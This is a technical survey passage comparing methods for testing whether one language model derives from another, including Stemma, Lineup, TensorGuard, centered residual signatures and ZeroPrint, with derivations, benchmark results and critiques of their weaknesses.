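To build a fingerprint, the auditor gives the source 3,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The source sees each question four times, with the options rotated so that each one appears once under every letter. This reveals whether the source prefers the option itself or only its letter. The auditor keeps a question if it meets three conditions:

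- The source chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations.
- The source's average score for that option is at least as high as for its strongest rival.
- An unrelated model, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, chooses that option in fewer than half of the rotations.

The auditor then ranks the remaining questions, favouring mistakes that the source makes confidently and the unrelated model rarely makes, and keeps the top 40. The suspect answers each one in four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source's mistake. An answer that names no valid option counts as a mismatch. Building the fingerprint requires the source's scores for each option, but no gradients.

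Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B chose the same option as the original model 32 times, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Across the full benchmark, the AUC was 0.751 with random questions and 0.967 with Stemma's selected questions.

The benchmark has 770 pairs of models from the seven families used in the main test of TrFP. At a 1% false-positive rate, Stemma identified 87.8% of derived models. In a second test, on 1,260 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.995 and identified 93.5%. The second test was easier in one respect, because it varied the prompts and sampling settings of seven instruction-tuned models without changing their weights. It shows that system prompts and temperature rarely prevent Stemma from identifying a model, but it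 adds little evidence about fine-tuning, merging or quantization.

A control experiment helps explain Stemma's advantage over simpler methods. One of these, Model Provenance Testing, compares the next token two models produce for each of 5,000 prompts. Its AUC in the main test was only 0.556, but many of the comparisons sent the source plain text and sent the suspect the same text inside a chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. When Zhang, Safronov and Martin sent plain text to both, Model Provenance Testing's AUC rose to 0.988, above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still did better at a 1% false-positive rate, identifying 90% of derived models, compared with 82% for Model Provenance Testing. Stemma's main advantage is therefore that it works despite differences in formatting, which an auditor can't always avoid when the suspect is behind an interface.

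Zhang, Safronov and Martin did not test Stemma against an adversary who tries to evade it. MMLU is public, so someone could train a copy on the correct answers and remove many of the inherited mistakes without knowing which 40 questions the auditor chose. Private questions would make this harder.

### Answers that depend on the conversation

Earlier messages in a conversation can affect a model's answers as much as formatting can. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers who send the first few messages of a conversation to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. Each new message resends the whole conversation, so later messages cost the most. In the paper's eight-message conversations, switching after the fourth message saved 52–61% of the bill.

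The switch is hard to detect because the cheaper model imitates the style of the earlier answers. A classifier trained to recognize models by their writing caught 97% of substitutions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for Claude Sonnet 5.5 when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when DeepSeek took over from Sonnet. When the substitute was Claude Haiku 5.5, the detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

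Tian traced the effect to style by rewriting the earlier answers while keeping their content. After another model restated them in its own words, the substitute's answers resembled the advertised model's much less. When the rewrite imitated a third model, the substitute's answers shifted towards that model's. Copied phrases did not explain the effect, because only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared earlier in the conversation, and masking them made no difference.

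Conversation history can also make a service appear to have substituted another model when it hasn't. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who had collected reference answers only in new conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma every time. Model Equality Testing had the same problem, rejecting the genuine model in at least 55% of trials for each of nine models.

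Tian's solution, a test called Lineup, collects the reference answers from the same conversation. After each reply from the reseller, the auditor sends the identical history to the official model several times, usually four. A scoring function, such as the classifier's estimate that the advertised model wrote the text, then ranks the reseller's reply among the official ones. If no scores are tied,

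u = (number of official replies that score lower + V) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of official replies and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller is honest, all five replies come from the same model with the same history, so the reseller's is equally likely to hold any rank, and u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true for any scoring function. A poor one makes substitutes harder to catch but does not increase false alarms.

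One reply is weak evidence, because an honest reseller's reply will rank last of five one time in five. The auditor therefore adds up −2 ln u over several replies. With four replies, the total exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time if the reseller is honest. If u is 0.1 for each of the four, the total is 18.4, which is high enough to reject the claim that the advertised model wrote the replies.

In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Lineup raised a false alarm in 5.6% of honest conversations and detected 81% of substitutions after four replies. The 16 official reference replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. They must use the same settings as the reseller and come from about the same time. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations.

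A dishonest reseller can recognize special probes and pass them to the genuine model. A simple classifier recognized 98% of several common kinds of probe while misclassifying 1% of ordinary requests. Lineup also avoids this problem, because it audits ordinary messages and sends no special probes.

Lineup checks whether the advertised model itself wrote the replies, not whether the model that wrote them descends from it, so a fine-tuned copy might fail. An auditor testing for descent can still take Lineup's precaution of giving the source, suspect and baseline models the same history, system prompt and formatting wherever the interface allows.

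## Using weight gradients as a fingerprint

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights can read its answers and also run the backward pass to record the weight gradients. These gradients look like a promising fingerprint because each one can depend on other parts of the network. In the earlier two-weight network, for example, the gradient for w₁ depended on w₂.

The main test that uses weight gradients is TensorGuard, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the paper that also reported REEF's three similar heatmaps. TensorGuard computes a separate gradient for each weight matrix instead of backpropagating a loss through the whole network. This severely limits what its fingerprint can show.

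### How TensorGuard works

Static methods run into difficulty when matrices with the same name have different shapes. The value projection, one of the attention matrices, is 1,024 × 4,096 in a Llama model and 1,024 × 2,304 in a Gemma model, so an auditor can't compare the two entry by entry. Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem, so TensorGuard measures how each matrix responds to noise and summarizes the response with statistics that can be computed for a matrix of any shape.

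1. The auditor merges the model's weight files into one. If the model comes with an adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning), the auditor folds it into the main weights.
2. The auditor sorts the weights by name into attention, feed-forward, embedding and normalization layers, and picks up to three from each category.
3. For each chosen matrix W, the auditor generates a noise vector x and computes the output o = xWᵀ. There are five kinds of noise, including ordinary Gaussian noise and adversarial noise, which shifts the input in a direction that increases the loss. A fixed random seed ensures that every model gets the same sequence of noise.
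4. The loss is the length of the output, L = ‖o‖. It involves no text and no next-token prediction.
5. The auditor computes the gradient of L with respect to W, then its mean, its standard deviation and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
6. The auditor repeats the process 30 times and averages the results.

The fingerprint has 16 numbers. Nine are the mean, standard deviation and norm of the gradients for the attention, feed-forward and embedding layers. Five describe the whole model: the same three statistics, plus skewness (how lopsided the distribution of gradient entries is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The last two are the total number of parameters and a count of layers. In the published example, the layer count is 10 for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so the count probably includes only the sampled layers.

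To identify a model's family, the auditor reduces each fingerprint to two numbers and groups the results with k-means clustering. K-means assigns every model to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Wu and colleagues used the fingerprints of eight known base models as the starting centres. If a new model's distance from every final centre exceeds 7, the auditor assigns it to none of the families.

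### Accuracy and cost

Wu and colleagues tested TensorGuard on 50 models derived from eight bases: three Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Mistral-7B. It matched 47 of them to the right base (94%). It wrongly matched a Gemma derivative to Llama-3.2-3B, a Qwen2.5-3B derivative to Llama-3.2-1B, and a Phi-4 derivative to Llama-3.1-8B.

The accuracy depended heavily on knowing the base models in advance.

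| Clustering method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| K-means starting from the eight base models | 94% |
| Hierarchical clustering | 78% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 76% |
| K-means with random starting points | 54% |
| DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions | 44% |

If the fingerprints formed eight well-separated groups, most of these methods would have found them. An auditor who already has a list of possible parents can reasonably use the base models as starting points, but the result shows only which listed parent is nearest. Every model in the test had its true parent on the list, so the 94% doesn't measure how often TensorGuard would wrongly match an independently trained model to a parent on the list.

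Extracting one fingerprint with TensorGuard took at least an hour and 20–30 GB of memory on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. AttnDiff takes about five minutes. Much of TensorGuard's time and memory use may be avoidable, because the gradient it needs has a simple formula.

### Why the size of the gradient doesn't depend on the weights

Suppose the noise vector is x = (1, 2) and the matrix turns it into the output o = (3, 4), which has length 5. The rates at which this length changes with the two outputs are 3/5 and 4/5. Each weight connects one input to one output, so its gradient is the input multiplied by the rate for that output:

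| | Output 1 (rate 0.6) | Output 2 (rate 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (value 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Input 2 (value 2) | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The squared entries are 0.36, 0.64, 1.44 and 2.56, which add up to 5, so the Frobenius norm is √5, the same as the length of x. If a different matrix turns the same x into (0, 10), the rates are 0 and 1, and the gradient has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2), so its norm is also √5.

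This always happens. Let u = o/‖o‖, the output scaled to length 1. The gradient's entry for input i and output j is xᵢuⱼ, so

‖G‖² = Σᵢⱼ xᵢ²uⱼ² = (Σᵢ xᵢ²)(Σⱼ uⱼ²) = ‖x‖² · 1

As long as the output isn't zero, the norm of the gradient equals the length of the noise vector, whatever the weights are. In the two-weight network, passing x = 2 through w₁ alone gives a gradient of 2 both before and after an adversary doubles w₁. This result follows from the published equations, but Wu and colleagues don't mention it.

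The standard deviation adds almost nothing. For a matrix with d inputs and m outputs, the variance of the gradient's entries is ‖x‖²/(dm) minus the square of their mean. When the mean is close to zero,

standard deviation ≈ ‖x‖ / √(dm)

If each coordinate of the noise has a variance of 1, ‖x‖ is about √d. The norm is then about √d and the standard deviation is about 1/√m, so we can estimate the matrix's input width from the norm and its output width from the standard deviation.

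This can be checked against the fingerprint that Wu and colleagues published for Llama-3.2-1B. The model's hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, and its feed-forward layers have 8,192 hidden units. All its attention matrices and two of its three feed-forward matrices take 2,048 inputs. The third feed-forward matrix, the down-projection, takes 8,192. The prediction for the feed-forward norm below assumes that the auditor sampled one feed-forward matrix of each input size.

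| Layers | Norm predicted from width | Printed norm | Standard deviation implied by printed norm | Printed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 45.3 | 48.1 | 0.024 to 0.047, depending on the matrices sampled | 0.041 |
| Feed-forward | 60.3 | 58.1 | 0.01418 | 0.01418 |
| Embedding | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.00295 | 0.00295 |

The predicted norms are within about 6% of the printed ones, even though the prediction uses no weights and treats all the noise as Gaussian. The matching standard deviations are weaker evidence for the derivation, because any matrix with a mean near zero would match. But they confirm that the standard deviation is redundant once the auditor knows the norm and the shape.

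Even the kurtosis is close to what we would predict without knowing the weights. If the entries of x and o both follow normal distributions, their products have a kurtosis of 3 × 3 − 3 = 6, and the printed value is 6.46. A weight matrix that produces a few unusually large outputs would raise the kurtosis, but in this example the effect is small.

The derivation also explains a result that Wu and colleagues interpreted differently. Under most kinds of noise, they measured gradient norms of 1.76–1.77 for down-projections and about 0.88 for other layers. A down-projection in Llama-3.2-1B takes four times as many inputs as the other layers, so its noise vector should be √4 = 2 times as long, which accounts for the whole difference. Wu and colleagues suggested instead that the down-projection is an information bottleneck that amplifies its response to noise. Random noise produced a wider range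 of norms, 1.66 to 1.93 for down-projections, which according to the formula can only come from a wider range of noise lengths. They concluded that random noise was better at exposing differences between layers.

There are two exceptions. Adversarial noise is computed from the weights, which can slightly affect its length. The proof also assumes one noise vector at a time, as in the published equations. If the software passed several through a matrix together, the weights would influence the norm, though only a little if the vectors were nearly at right angles, as random vectors with many entries are. The documentation for the released code, security-pride's *TensorGuard*, confirms that the test needs no text. In its example, the user supplies only weight files and a number of samples, which is set to 15 instead of the paper's 30.

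### Sorting models by their dimensions

Of the 16 numbers in the fingerprint, four are norms, four are standard deviations, and two are counts of parameters and layers. All ten depend almost entirely on the model's architecture. The weights can influence the other six, which are four means close to zero, the skewness and the kurtosis.

This explains how TensorGuard can sort models into families without detecting descent. Fine-tuning doesn't normally change the shape of any matrix, so a fine-tuned copy keeps nearly the same fingerprint as its parent, but an independent model with the same dimensions would have nearly the same fingerprint too. Wu and colleagues say the method is robust to reordering the weights, and the formula supports this. However, replacing all the weights with random numbers would also leave the norms unchanged.

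Wu and colleagues don't report how TensorGuard compares with assigning each of the 50 models to the base model with the nearest parameter count. That comparison would show how much the gradients contribute. The simpler method might have worked about as well, because the eight base models all have different numbers of parameters, from about 1.2 billion to 14.7 billion, and fine-tuning usually doesn't change that number. Wu and colleagues attribute the three errors to extensive fine-tuning, but the misplaced Gemma model is called "gemma-3-4b-novision", which suggests that someone removed the part that processes images. That would change the parameter count and possibly which layers the method sampled.

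Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are the hardest pair in the test. They come from different companies, but both have 32 layers, 4,096-dimensional hidden states and feed-forward layers with 14,336 units. Their attention matrices have the same shapes. The main difference in size is the vocabulary, which has 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 32,000 in Mistral-7B. The larger vocabulary adds about 0.8 billion parameters to the embedding and output tables, which accounts for the whole gap between Llama's 8.03 billion parameters and Mistral's 7.24 billion.

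Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B should therefore have almost the same norms and standard deviations for attention and feed-forward layers. TensorGuard separated their derivatives, but the difference in vocabulary size could explain this. The predicted standard deviation for the embedding layer is 0.0028 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0056 for Mistral-7B, and the total parameter counts also differ. As with TrFP, a stricter test would include Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber. These three have the same widths, depth and vocabulary size, so only the six remaining numbers could distinguish them. No two of the eight base models match this closely.

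Wu and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion had remarkably similar fingerprints, even though different companies trained them on separate data. They suggested that models with similar architectures and training strategies might converge to similar gradient patterns. The derivation provides a simpler explanation, since similar dimensions produce similar norms and standard deviations even without training. Liu and colleagues also warn that most methods based on activations or gradients may not reliably distinguish closely related models with similar architectures.

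In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) tested TensorGuard on models that process both images and text. Its AUC was 0.846, while HuRef, which compares weights, reached 0.978. At a 1% false-positive rate, TensorGuard identified only 49% of derived models and HuRef identified 86%. A modified version of TensorGuard was also the backward method that trailed the static methods on Shao and colleagues' benchmark.

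TensorGuard gave high scores, between 0.989 and 0.9995, to all five pairs that Huang and colleagues selected as difficult. Not all of these scores are false matches, because some of the pairs do share a source. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B are both built on the language model Qwen3-8B and differ in how their developers added image processing. A better example of a false match is the 0.996 score for Pixtral-12B and Idefics2-8B, whose language models come from the same company but differ in size.

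TensorGuard's AUC was 0.989 for models with fine-tuned adapters but 0.686 for merged models. A fingerprint made only of dimensions wouldn't explain this gap, because merging normally leaves every matrix the same shape. If most scores are as close to 1 as those of the five pairs, small differences in the means, the kurtosis or the noise could determine how pairs rank. The test may also have used different settings from the original.

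### Gradients of the next-token loss

A fingerprint could instead use the gradient of an ordinary next-token loss, computed through the whole network. The auditor would give the model a text, measure its loss on the token that follows, and work back through every layer. For a matrix that processes a single token, the gradient would be

G = hᵀδ, with norm ‖h‖ · ‖δ‖

Here h is the vector that the matrix receives, and δ contains the rates at which the loss changes with the matrix's outputs. The earlier layers determine h, and δ also depends on the later ones, so changing a matrix almost anywhere in the network would affect the gradient. TensorGuard's gradient has the same form, but its factors are arbitrary noise and a vector scaled to length 1. Rescaling the two-weight network, for example, changed both of its weight gradients but not TensorGuard's gradient for w₁.

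The two models would need the same inputs and the same targets. This is difficult when they use different tokenizers, because one might treat a word as a single token while the other splits it into three, so the next token would differ. The auditor could choose passages that both tokenizers split the same way, or add up the loss over a whole passage, which measures the probability each model assigns to the text. Otherwise, independent models might look different only because of their tokenizers, which would make the test seem better at recognizing separate origins than it is.

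The test would also have to be unaffected by the order of the hidden units. Reordering them reorders the entries of the gradient, so comparing entries by position would fail. REEF's solution would also work here if the Gram matrices were built from the probes' gradients instead of their hidden states. Rescaling needs a separate remedy, such as multiplying each gradient entry by the corresponding weight, as in the two-weight network.

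The size of the gradient also depends on the model's confidence. When a model gives the correct token a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero. Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence about a particular text, which would change the gradient's size even if its direction stayed similar. Scaling each probe's gradient to the same length would reduce this problem, unless the gradient was so small that rounding errors dominated.

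Storage would be a problem as well. A model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion gradients per probe, which take up 14 GB at 16-bit precision, or 2.8 TB for 200 probes. But the auditor doesn't have to store them all, because the dot product of two single-token gradients is

⟨G₁, G₂⟩ = (h₁ · h₂)(δ₁ · δ₂)

and therefore requires only the vectors h and δ.

This formula also suggests a weakness. The first factor measures how similar two probes are in the forward pass. REEF uses the same kind of information, and independent models can agree closely on it. The second factor adds information that REEF doesn't use. It might reveal more about a particular training run, but it might also converge across independent models, since they are all trained to predict the same tokens. Only a test on independent models with matching architectures could settle this.

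No published origin test appears to use whole-network gradients of the next-token loss as its fingerprint. The closest method may be *RESF* (2025), which uses a gradient to find prompts whose answers change most when the weights change, then compares the answers, not the gradients. RESF is meant to detect tampering, whereas an origin test has to recognize a model even after it has been altered. ZeroPrint, introduced in *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses estimated input gradients instead of weight gradients.

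### Structure that accumulates in the weights

Gradients also leave a lasting record, because a trained model's weights are its starting weights plus the sum of all its updates. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) found that this sum develops a structure barely visible in any single gradient.

The structure appears in residual blocks, which, like transformer layers, add their result to the vector they receive. A feed-forward block uses one matrix, W_in, to map the hidden state to its hidden units and another, W_out, to map them back. Multiplying the two gives the branch product

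M = W_out · W_in

which has one row and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state. Its diagonal entries describe roughly how strongly each coordinate affects itself through the block, ignoring the nonlinear function in between. The score for this structure is

s = |tr(M)| / ‖M‖

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is high when M resembles a multiple of the identity matrix, which has equal values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

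Thakur and Khoury tracked this score during training, along with a similar measure for the gradients. The gradient measure stayed at about 0.15, while the score for the weights rose to about 4.0. A small but consistent tendency can produce this pattern. Suppose every update adds 0.01 in one fixed direction and a random change of size 1 in other directions. The fixed part is invisible in a single update, but after a million updates it has grown to 10,000, while the random changes have mostly cancelled and reached only about 1,000.

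Two further experiments support the idea that coordinated updates build the structure. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the gradients for W_out between blocks during training, the final score was 68% lower. When they added artificial diagonal updates to the weights, the structure appeared without any training. The structure did not develop in a network without residual connections. They suggest that updates to W_in and W_out become correlated because both affect the loss through the same block, but they describe this explanation as plausible but not proven.

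The accumulated structure can't be used to identify a model's parent, because independently trained models develop it too. A score based on this structure alone detected shared origin with an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than chance. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove the structure and compare what is left. Suppose M has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5). Its diagonal entries average 4, and subtracting 4 from each diagonal entry leaves the rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1), whose diagonal adds up to zero. The auditor computes this remainder, called a centered residual signature, for every block of both models. An algorithm then pairs up the blocks to maximize their total similarity. The final score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, with less weight on blocks where the diagonal structure is weak.

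This method is static because it needs neither probe inputs nor gradients. The branch product M is a matrix version of w₁ · w₂ in the two-weight network, so it stays the same if a block's hidden units are permuted, or rescaled in a way that preserves the model's answers. M is much harder to match by accident than that single number because it has nearly 17 million entries per block when there are 4,096 coordinates.

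Thakur and Khoury compared Llama-2-7B with three derived models and seven independent ones with the same depth and widths. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna scored above 0.99, and Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the independent models scored above 0.0004. They included OpenLLaMA and Amber, so the method passed the stricter kind of test; TensorGuard has not yet been tested this way. In experiments with small GPT-2-style models, students trained from fresh weights to imitate a source scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models.

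Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score of any independent model. With only seven such models, the risk of a false match could be as high as one in eight, although the wide gap between the scores suggests it is lower.

Comparing the weights themselves also works well when nobody has disguised the copy. Thakur and Khoury found a cosine similarity of only 0.158 between the weights of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which they treat as independent, but at least 0.93 between each model's instruction-tuned version and its base. After they permuted the hidden units of the instruction-tuned versions, the weight similarity almost disappeared, while the scores from the centered signatures did not change.

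The signatures don't withstand every permutation, however. An adversary can also reorder the coordinates of the hidden state that passes between layers, as long as the embeddings, the normalization weights and every connected matrix are reordered to match. The model's answers stay the same, but the rows and columns of M are reordered. In the example above, swapping the two coordinates changes the remainder to the rows (1, 2) and (1, −1), and its cosine similarity with the original is 2/7, or 0.29. In a large model it would probably fall close to zero. Thakur and Khoury considered rotations of the hidden state and argued that the separate normalization weight for each coordinate prevents them. These weights do prevent most rotations, but they don't prevent a reordering, because the adversary can reorder them as well. The auditor could try to recover the original order from the embedding tables,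 as with SeedPrints.

An adversary can also train a copy to lower its similarity score. In an experiment on a small network, Thakur and Khoury reduced the similarity between a model and its altered copy to the level of an independent model, and this increased the copy's loss by only 1.5%. Pushing the score clearly below that level increased the loss by 12%. They did not try this attack on a language model. The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state width, so it can't compare a source with a shallower or narrower copy.

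## Estimating input gradients from a model's answers

An auditor needs the suspect model's weights to compute its weight gradients, but can estimate its input gradients by sending prompts and reading the answers. ZeroPrint, which Shao and colleagues presented at the Web Conference in 2026, estimates them by changing a few words in a prompt and measuring how the answers change. It counts as a backward method because its fingerprint consists of estimated gradients, although the auditor never runs a backward pass.

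### A gradient from two queries

Zeroth-order estimation approximates a derivative using only a function's values. The two-weight network described earlier returns 3 for an input of 2 and 3.15 for an input of 2.1. Dividing the change in output by the change in input gives 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which is the network's input gradient.

The estimate is exact only because that network computes a straight line. For y = x², the same two inputs give 4 and 4.41, so the estimate is 4.1, while the true gradient at 2 is 4. A smaller step reduces the error. Inputs of 2 and 2.01 give an estimate of 4.01.

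Random variation in the answers can cause large errors in the gradient estimate when the step is small. Suppose each output of the two-weight network has a typical random error of 0.05. The difference between two outputs then has a typical error of √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07. Dividing by 0.1 gives an error of 0.7 in the estimate, almost half the gradient. Averaging 20 outputs at each input reduces this error to 0.16. A longer step would also reduce it, but would increase the error from curvature.

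### How ZeroPrint works

ZeroPrint changes the input by replacing words, because a number such as 0.1 can't be added to text. It measures the size of each change with a text embedding model of the kind LLMmap uses.

1. The auditor takes two exercises from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each base prompt consists of an instruction to complete the code and the first 20 words of the exercise. Shao and colleagues chose completion because models can do it even before instruction tuning.
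2. The auditor writes four variants of each base prompt. Each variant replaces three randomly chosen words with words that have similar vectors in GloVe, an older collection of word embeddings.
3. The auditor sends each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times, for a total of 200 queries.
4. The embedding model turns every prompt and answer into a vector of 768 numbers. The auditor averages the 20 answer vectors for each prompt.
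5. For each variant, the auditor subtracts the base prompt's vector from the variant's to get the input change Δx. The same subtraction for the averaged answers gives the output change Δy.
6. For each base prompt, the auditor finds the matrix J that minimizes Σ‖Δyⱼ − JΔxⱼ‖² + α‖J‖², where j runs over the four variants and α = 0.001. The first part makes J predict the output changes from the input changes, and the second keeps its entries small. This is called ridge regression.
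7. The auditor averages the two matrices to get the model's estimated Jacobian, then computes the Pearson correlation between the source's entries and the suspect's. A high correlation counts as evidence of shared origin.

The substitutions often change the meaning, though they are meant to preserve it. In one example from Shao and colleagues, "Write a function" becomes "Book a function" and "True" becomes "Fact". GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, whether or not one can replace the other. The steps are therefore fairly large, so J describes the average effect of a step instead of the slope at one point.

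Four variants also can't determine a matrix with 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers and there is one variant, with Δx = (0.3, 0.4) and Δy = (0.1, −0.2). If we ignore the tiny α, the regression gives a J with rows (0.12, 0.16) and (−0.24, −0.32). Multiplying J by Δx gives (0.1, −0.2), which matches Δy. Multiplying it by (0.4, −0.3), which is at right angles to Δx, gives (0, 0). The regression gives zeros there because no query tested that direction, and the model may still respond to changes in it. With four variants, J can describe at most four of the 768 directions.

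### Accuracy and cost

Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models from an earlier paper by the same group. They limited each method to 200 queries per model.

| Method | What it uses | AUC | Derived pairs identified at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Hidden states | 0.896 | 63% |
| ZeroPrint | Answers | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | Answers, and the source's weights | 0.712 | 23% |
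| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Answers | 0.581 | 28% |

SEF (sentence embedding fingerprinting) compares the embeddings of answers directly, without altering the prompts. ZeroPrint's AUC was the highest of the five tests that use answers, but its lead over TRAP was smaller than the variation between runs.

ZeroPrint takes little compute to run. Fingerprinting and checking four models took 425 seconds on one graphics card, less than two minutes each. REEF and LLMmap were faster, and the other three methods were slower.

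Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran ZeroPrint on the same benchmark in *SetPrint* and got an AUC of 0.721, so the original result appears reproducible. But that result pools fine-tuned, merged, quantized and re-prompted models, and Shao and colleagues don't break it down by type of alteration. Zhang and colleagues, who tested ZeroPrint while developing Stemma, give a partial breakdown. The table shows ZeroPrint's AUC in their tests.

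| What differed between source and suspect | Pretrained sources | Instruction-tuned sources | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with each model's usual prompt format | 0.535 | 0.775 | 0.617 |
| System prompts, retrieved text or sampling settings | 0.623 | 0.868 | 0.670 |
| Weights, with plain text for every model | 0.738 | 0.868 | 0.807 |

For pretrained sources, ZeroPrint did barely better than chance because of the same mismatch between plain text and chat templates that hampered Model Provenance Testing. Using plain text throughout raised ZeroPrint's overall AUC from 0.617 to 0.807, compared with 0.988 for Model Provenance Testing, which uses far more prompts. ZeroPrint still identified only 13% of derived pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

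*Beyond QA Matching* also found ZeroPrint weaker than ordinary comparisons of answers. ZeroPrint ranked the true parent first for 7 of 22 models, while Model Equality Testing and a count of how often two models chose the same multiple-choice option each did so for 14. ZeroPrint had beaten Model Equality Testing on LeaFBench, so which of these two methods does better depends on the benchmark.

Outside a benchmark, a service built for another purpose, such as a medical assistant, may refuse to complete code, as Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *AdaptPrint*. If it refused all ten prompts in similar words, the output changes would mostly be random variation in wording. AdaptPrint instead writes questions suited to the service, but it aims to identify a model from a list of candidates rather than test for descent.

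### Sampling noise and the choice of embedding

Repeating each prompt raised ZeroPrint's AUC substantially, from 0.607 with one answer per prompt to 0.720 with 20, after which it levelled off.

Shao and colleagues fingerprinted GPT-4o-mini twice through its public interface, and the two fingerprints had a correlation of 0.943. Since the model was the same, the shortfall from 1 presumably comes from random sampling. If the errors in the two fingerprints were independent, the remaining noise made up roughly 6% of the variance. With one answer per prompt instead of 20, the noise variance would be 20 times larger, and the correlation between the fingerprints would fall to about 0.45.

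The same test compared GPT-4o-mini with three independent models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.58, far above zero, probably because competent models react in partly similar ways when "write a function" becomes "book a function" in an instruction. As with hidden states, an auditor would need a baseline of independent models to interpret a score. The test included no derived models, so it shows that ZeroPrint can recognize the same model again, but not whether it can recognize a descendant.

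Using 14 variants per base prompt instead of 4 also raised the AUC, to 0.778, but it increased the number of queries from 200 to 600. Varying the number of base prompts between one and five made little difference.

The choice of base prompts had a larger effect. The AUC was 0.622 with questions from TruthfulQA, 0.665 and 0.676 with two reading-comprehension datasets, and 0.698 with passages from Wikipedia. Shao and colleagues suggest that code works best because related models complete it more uniformly than ordinary text. They compared these options on the same benchmark they used for their main result, so the AUC of 0.720 may be slightly too high.

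They also tried five embedding models. The AUC was 0.683 with vectors of 256 numbers, 0.702 with 384, about 0.72 for both models with 768, and 0.698 with 1,024. They attribute the drop at 1,024 to the larger Jacobian, which the auditor has to estimate from the same number of queries. This explanation is uncertain because J covers at most four directions per base prompt whatever its size, and the embedding models differ in much more than vector length. The drop is also not much larger than the variation between runs.

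A more basic limitation is that the auditor can detect only changes that affect the embedding. If the embedding model gives nearly the same vector to two programs that differ only in their variable names, the language model's consistent naming habits will barely affect the fingerprint. The embedding model also determines Δx, so the estimated Jacobian describes the language model and the embedding model together.

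Shao and colleagues tested two ways of disguising a copy. They either had a small language model rewrite each prompt before the copy received it or added random noise to the copy's next-token scores. Correlations with the original stayed between 0.865 and 0.913, and the strongest noise lowered them no more than the weakest. But all the noise was weak, with a standard deviation of at most 0.15. Sampling tokens at a temperature of 1 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.28 to every score and taking the highest. Neither attack involved training the copy to react differently to altered prompts, which would be a more direct way to evade ZeroPrint.

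### The argument from Fisher information

Shao and colleagues chose gradients because they believe that gradients contain more information about a model's weights than its outputs do. Their informal reason is that the nonlinear functions between a weight and the output lose information. This isn't decisive, because the gradient also passes through the derivative of each nonlinear function. They support it with a theorem about one unit:

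Y = f(WX + K)

Let Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W the weight, K a constant and f a nonlinear function. The input gradient is D = dY/dX = W · f′(WX + K).

The theorem compares the Fisher information in Y and D. Fisher information measures how strongly the probability distribution of an observation depends on an unknown quantity, here W. Its inverse is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate from one observation can have, so more information allows a more precise estimate. If the observation has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, its Fisher information is

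I = (dμ/dW)² / v + (dv/dW)² / (2v²)

Shao and colleagues assume that X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Then WX + K has mean K and variance W²σ². The mean doesn't depend on W, and the derivative of the variance is 2Wσ², so

I = (2Wσ²)² / (2W⁴σ⁴) = 2/W²

Applying f can't add information about W (the data-processing inequality), so the output Y contains at most 2/W². It contains exactly that much if f is close to a straight line near K and not flat there.

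For the gradient, let c₁ and c₂ be the first and second derivatives of f at K, with c₂ not zero. Approximating f′ by a straight line gives

D ≈ W(c₁ + c₂WX) = c₁W + c₂W²X

This has mean c₁W and variance c₂²W⁴σ². The derivatives of these with respect to W are c₁ and 4c₂²W³σ². Substituting them into the formula gives

I = c₁² / (c₂²W⁴σ²) + (4c₂²W³σ²)² / (2c₂⁴W⁸σ⁴) = c₁² / (c₂²W⁴σ²) + 8/W²

Dividing by 2/W² gives the ratio in the theorem:

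4 + c₁² / (2c₂²W²σ²)

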